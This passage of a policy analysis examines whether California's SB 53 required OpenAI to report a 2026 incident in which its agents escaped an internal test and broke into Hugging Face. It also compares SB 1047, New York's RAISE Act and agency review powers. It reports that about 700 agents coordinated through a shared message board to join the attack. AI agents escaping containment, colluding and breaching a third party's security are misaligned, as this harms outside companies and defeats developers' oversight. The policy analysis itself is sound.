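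The companies disclosed much more than an SB 53 report would have required. Such a report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI described the failures that combined to cause the break-in, and let METR, Redwood Research (another AI safety group) and the security company CrowdStrike investigate. The investigators found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Bauer-Kahan told Snow that this kind of disclosure was probably more helpful to the state than anything it would get under SB 53.

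But OpenAI also limited the investigation. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were or how well it had responded. A regulator would most want answers to those questions, but a basic report under SB 53 would not have provided them either.

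Relying on voluntary disclosure also favours companies that stay silent. When KQED published its report in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping containment. Nobody outside the other companies could tell whether they had had no such incidents or had chosen not to mention them. Arnold and Llerena write that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that does not cooperate.

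The incidents should still affect the duties that apply between reports. If OpenAI's assessment of internal use was accurate before July, it would need to change after agents escaped from an internal test and attacked another company. The state could then learn about the danger from a quarterly summary even if the break-in itself was not reportable, but that summary would be confidential and could describe the risk without describing the incident.

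### Other ways to decide what developers must report

Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, and he has a good case. The bill would have required developers to report safety incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm through one of several events, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the theft or escape of its weights, and a critical failure of the developer's controls. None of these events had to involve injury or deception. New York's first RAISE Act used almost the same list.

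Both texts still required an increased risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have argued that the break-in was too minor to show one. But the state would not also have had to prove that the models deceived anyone. Wiener's broader claim that critics had been wrong about the dangers is harder to test, because the break-in caused far less harm than the disasters SB 1047 described.

Cal OES defended the current approach, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, since an office that received a report about every failed test might miss the important ones. But a state can reduce that problem by requiring little detail in most reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest collecting brief notices about a wide range of unexpected events and saving detailed reports for the worst. They would also let officials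 investigate incidents and adjust the list of reportable ones as they learn which matter.

In August, OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The definition has no threshold for casualties or property damage and does not require deception, so it would cover the break-in at Hugging Face. It would not cover a theft of model weights from the developer itself, or an agent that disrupted another company without touching confidential information.

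OpenAI's proposal would also have helped with models still in training. SB 53 covers only a model that "was trained" past the computing threshold, but a model might be able to attack another company before then. OpenAI published the proposal in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. The proposal would have added a new kind of serious incident without changing the definition of catastrophic risk.

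### Who can review the definition

When Mission Local asked about the break-in, a spokesperson for Governor Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the annual review that the law requires of California's Department of Technology has to cover only the three terms for models and developers, not "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", the two terms that determined whether OpenAI had to report.

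The factors the department must consider confirm that the review is about which companies and models the law covers. They include how early a developer can tell whether it qualifies, how simple the test is, whether outsiders can verify the answer, and comparable federal and international thresholds. The review could address one concern Anthropic's witness raised at the hearing, that less capable models are now doing dangerous things and the computing threshold may be too high. But lowering that threshold would not have made the break-in at Hugging Face reportable, because the rules on injury, damage and deception would have stayed the same.

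The department could still comment on the wider definition, and the legislature can amend any part of the law without waiting for a recommendation. Snow told legislators that Cal OES was evaluating the thresholds and would work with them if changes were needed. But Cal OES cannot change the thresholds itself, because SB 53 lets it make regulations only to accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's.

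The reviews in New York and Illinois are wider, since the agencies' annual reports can recommend changes to any part of their state's act. The office that administers New York's act can also act without new legislation, because section 1429 of the amended act lets it make rules to implement the law and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The office might require developers to report break-ins by their models even when nobody was hurt, though it could not rewrite the statutory definition. The operative sections of the engrossed Illinois bill give that state's agency no comparable power.

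A developer could challenge such a rule for making policy that New York's legislature had left out. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's smoking restrictions because the agency had gone beyond carrying out the legislature's choices. The AI office would have a better argument than that agency did, since the legislature expressly mentioned further reporting requirements. Its case would be stronger if the rule covered only events that reveal something about catastrophic risk than if it covered unrelated harms such as small frauds.

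California's first official reports under SB 53 are due around 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology must deliver its recommendations by that date. Cal OES must begin publishing annual reports on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower disclosures. The Cal OES report will contain only anonymous, combined information about incidents the office has reviewed. If Cal OES keeps to the view Snow gave in August, its report could leave out the best-known AI security incident of the year.
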